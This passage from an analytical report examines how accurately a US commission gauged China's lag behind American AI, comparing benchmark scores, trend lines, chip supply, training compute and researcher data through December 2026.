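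CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and drew a trend line through each group. The lines are about eight months apart. V4 also performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests in one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Its comparison covers Chinese models up to December 2025.

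The number of months also depends on how testers define the gap. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 and its o1 had scored 142.7. There are three ways to calculate R1's lag:

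- from the release of o1-mini, the American model just below it: four months
- from the release of o1, the model just above it: one month
- from the 3.3-point gap with o1, at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI found the frontier was rising: about three months

scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines, as CAISI does, because a single release date has less influence on the result.

### The one- to two-year lag

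In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission relied on two estimates from people in the industry of how far Chinese AI models lagged behind American ones. One estimate was at least a year and the other was at least two years. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, so the first estimate was about right and the second was too long. The second also conflicted with analysts cited in the same chapter of the commission's report, who thought Chinese models had matched GPT-4 within 15 months.

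The larger problem was that the estimates were already seven to nine months old when the commission published them in November 2024. Two months later, R1 was only one to four months behind. The commission could not have looked up a better figure, because Epoch AI had not yet published its index, but it could have asked a witness to compare recent test results.

In November 2025 the commission understated the American lead, after overstating it a year earlier. It judged that DeepSeek's models performed about as well as leading American ones. That was close to the truth when R1 came out, but American companies had since moved ahead. On November 18, the day the commission sent its report to Congress, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released 12 days earlier, scored 145.1. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese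 model at its release but still trailed the best American ones. The commission made both mistakes because its evidence was several months old.

### Why percentages, prices and popularity give different answers

The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

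A gap of a few percent can mean a lag of many months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 9.4 points, or about 6 percent, below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. At the frontier's usual pace, that difference is eight months of progress. The percentage depends partly on the index's arbitrary starting point. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same difference would be 17 percent.

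The choice of tests matters too, as CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
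| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The last three tests, where the gaps are widest, did not appear in DeepSeek's own report. On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. Both models score nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test can no longer distinguish them. Developers can also raise their models' scores on public tests, even unintentionally, by training on similar material. This is harder with PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, but that also prevents outsiders from checking its questions.

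CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the single hacking test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. The gap is much smaller for mathematics alone. CAISI also has an institutional interest in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

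CAISI compared the cost of V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. DeepSeek charged less than OpenAI for output but more than twice as much for new input. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out harder work that V4 could not do. A company with routine work might reasonably choose V4 even though it is eight months behind.

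Which country's models are more popular also depends on the measure. Chinese models lead in downloads, as Luong reported, while American models receive most visits to chatbot websites. Free models attract developers who want to modify them, so their downloads are weak evidence that they are more capable.

### High-end chips at scale

The commission's 2024 forecast on chips has held for two years. The commission gave no date, but reasoned that SMIC could not make enough working chips with older equipment. SMIC's yields were still low in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The American company xAI had about that many Nvidia chips at its Memphis site alone. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but even if Huawei had made several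 times as many chips, it would still have been far behind Nvidia.

Memory was another obstacle. In 2024 the commission noted that China's only large producers of high-bandwidth memory were two companies under US sanctions. In 2026 China was still behind in both memory and the performance of Huawei's chips.

Developers can train large models on Chinese chips. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. But Huawei designs the chips and writes their software, so its engineers could solve problems that would stop a customer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one.

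Chinese developers, including the founders of DeepSeek and MiniMax, have complained about shortages of computing power for more than two years. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing resources. These companies compete with one another and have little reason to coordinate their complaints, even though a shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model.

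The commission's 2023 forecast that smuggling would probably not be viable in the long term was less accurate. Smuggling continued on a large scale in 2025, as the commission's own 2023 evidence had suggested it would. An A100 sold in Shenzhen for about 65 percent above Nvidia's suggested price, which gave smugglers a strong reason to continue. The commission expected tighter controls to stop them and gave too little weight to those profits.

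### Computing power

The commission correctly judged in 2024 that the United States led in compute. Epoch AI has since estimated how many calculations developers used to train individual models.

| Model | Country | Release | Calculations in training (trillion trillion) | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
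| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The three Chinese developers each used less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet their models scored far higher. This supports the commission's 2025 judgement that China could build strong models with less computing power. R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute, but the comparison favors R1 because R1 reasons at length before answering and the tested version of Grok 3 does not.

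The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. All of the estimates also leave out the computing power used to run experiments and serve customers, where a company with more chips has a further advantage.

### The two statements from 2017

The 2017 finding that China was "on par" in AI is hard to test directly because nobody had a broad index of AI models then. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, but those are mostly language models, which were far less important in 2017. Most of the evidence the commission cited at the time showed an American lead, which is a stronger objection to the finding. A better comparison appeared in early 2018, when the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding, compiled figures on hardware, data, research and companies. Its index of national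 AI potential gave China 17 points and the United States 33. The index depends on Ding's choice of measures, but a nearly twofold difference is hard to reconcile with parity.

The commission's forecast for exascale computers was better. It expected China to have one in 2020 and the United States in 2021. The Chinese date came from an official at the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, who said that China first needed breakthroughs in processors, and the American date depended on federal funding. China reportedly had an exascale machine running in 2021, and researchers who used it won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for scientific computing. The American machine Frontier reached exascale speed in May 2022.

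Both countries were therefore about a year late, but China still appears to have been first. The Chinese machine's operators did not enter it in the voluntary list of the world's top 500 supercomputers, so outsiders cannot compare it properly with Frontier. Finishing first gave China little visible advantage in language models, which companies train on their own clusters of AI chips.

### Where leading researchers train and work

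The commission's 2024 figures on AI talent came from the think tank MacroPolo and described 2022. If the American lead among the top 20 percent of AI researchers had kept shrinking as fast as it did between 2019 and 2022, it would have disappeared before the commission published its report. The figures could therefore have been out of date by publication, though two surveys are too few for a reliable forecast.

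In 2022, China was already stronger in training top AI researchers than in employing them. According to MacroPolo, 47 percent of these researchers had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, but only 28 percent worked there.

In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment reported that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. The same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

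These findings are compatible because the United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had, while China has trained enough people at home to build a leading company without many of those researchers. Research output has also shifted, with China accounting for 41 percent of top AI papers in Stanford's 2026 index, according to Caixin Global. This evidence does not establish which country now employs more of the best researchers, so the commission would need a newer survey to repeat its 2024 judgment with confidence.

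### The position in December 2026

American companies still have the most capable public models overall, and the best Chinese models trail by roughly four to nine months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is an indirect measure of China's position, because some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed.

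Epoch AI's four-month figure and CAISI's eight-month figure differ mainly because the two organizations converted similar gaps in capability into months differently. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed V4 near GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best model it tested. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take seven months to rise 8 points, so the four-month lag suggests that it had recently been rising faster.

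The gap also changes with each major release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out multi-step programming tasks, and Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the overall gap fell by a third in one month. By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that they could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

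An estimate for the single best model does not show how many Chinese companies are close behind it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. CAISI had noticed the growing number of strong Chinese developers when it tested Kimi in 2025. If DeepSeek falls behind, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai can take its place. The commission's 2025 forecast of continued competitiveness is therefore more likely to hold than it was when DeepSeek had few strong Chinese rivals. All of these companies still face the shortage of advanced chips.
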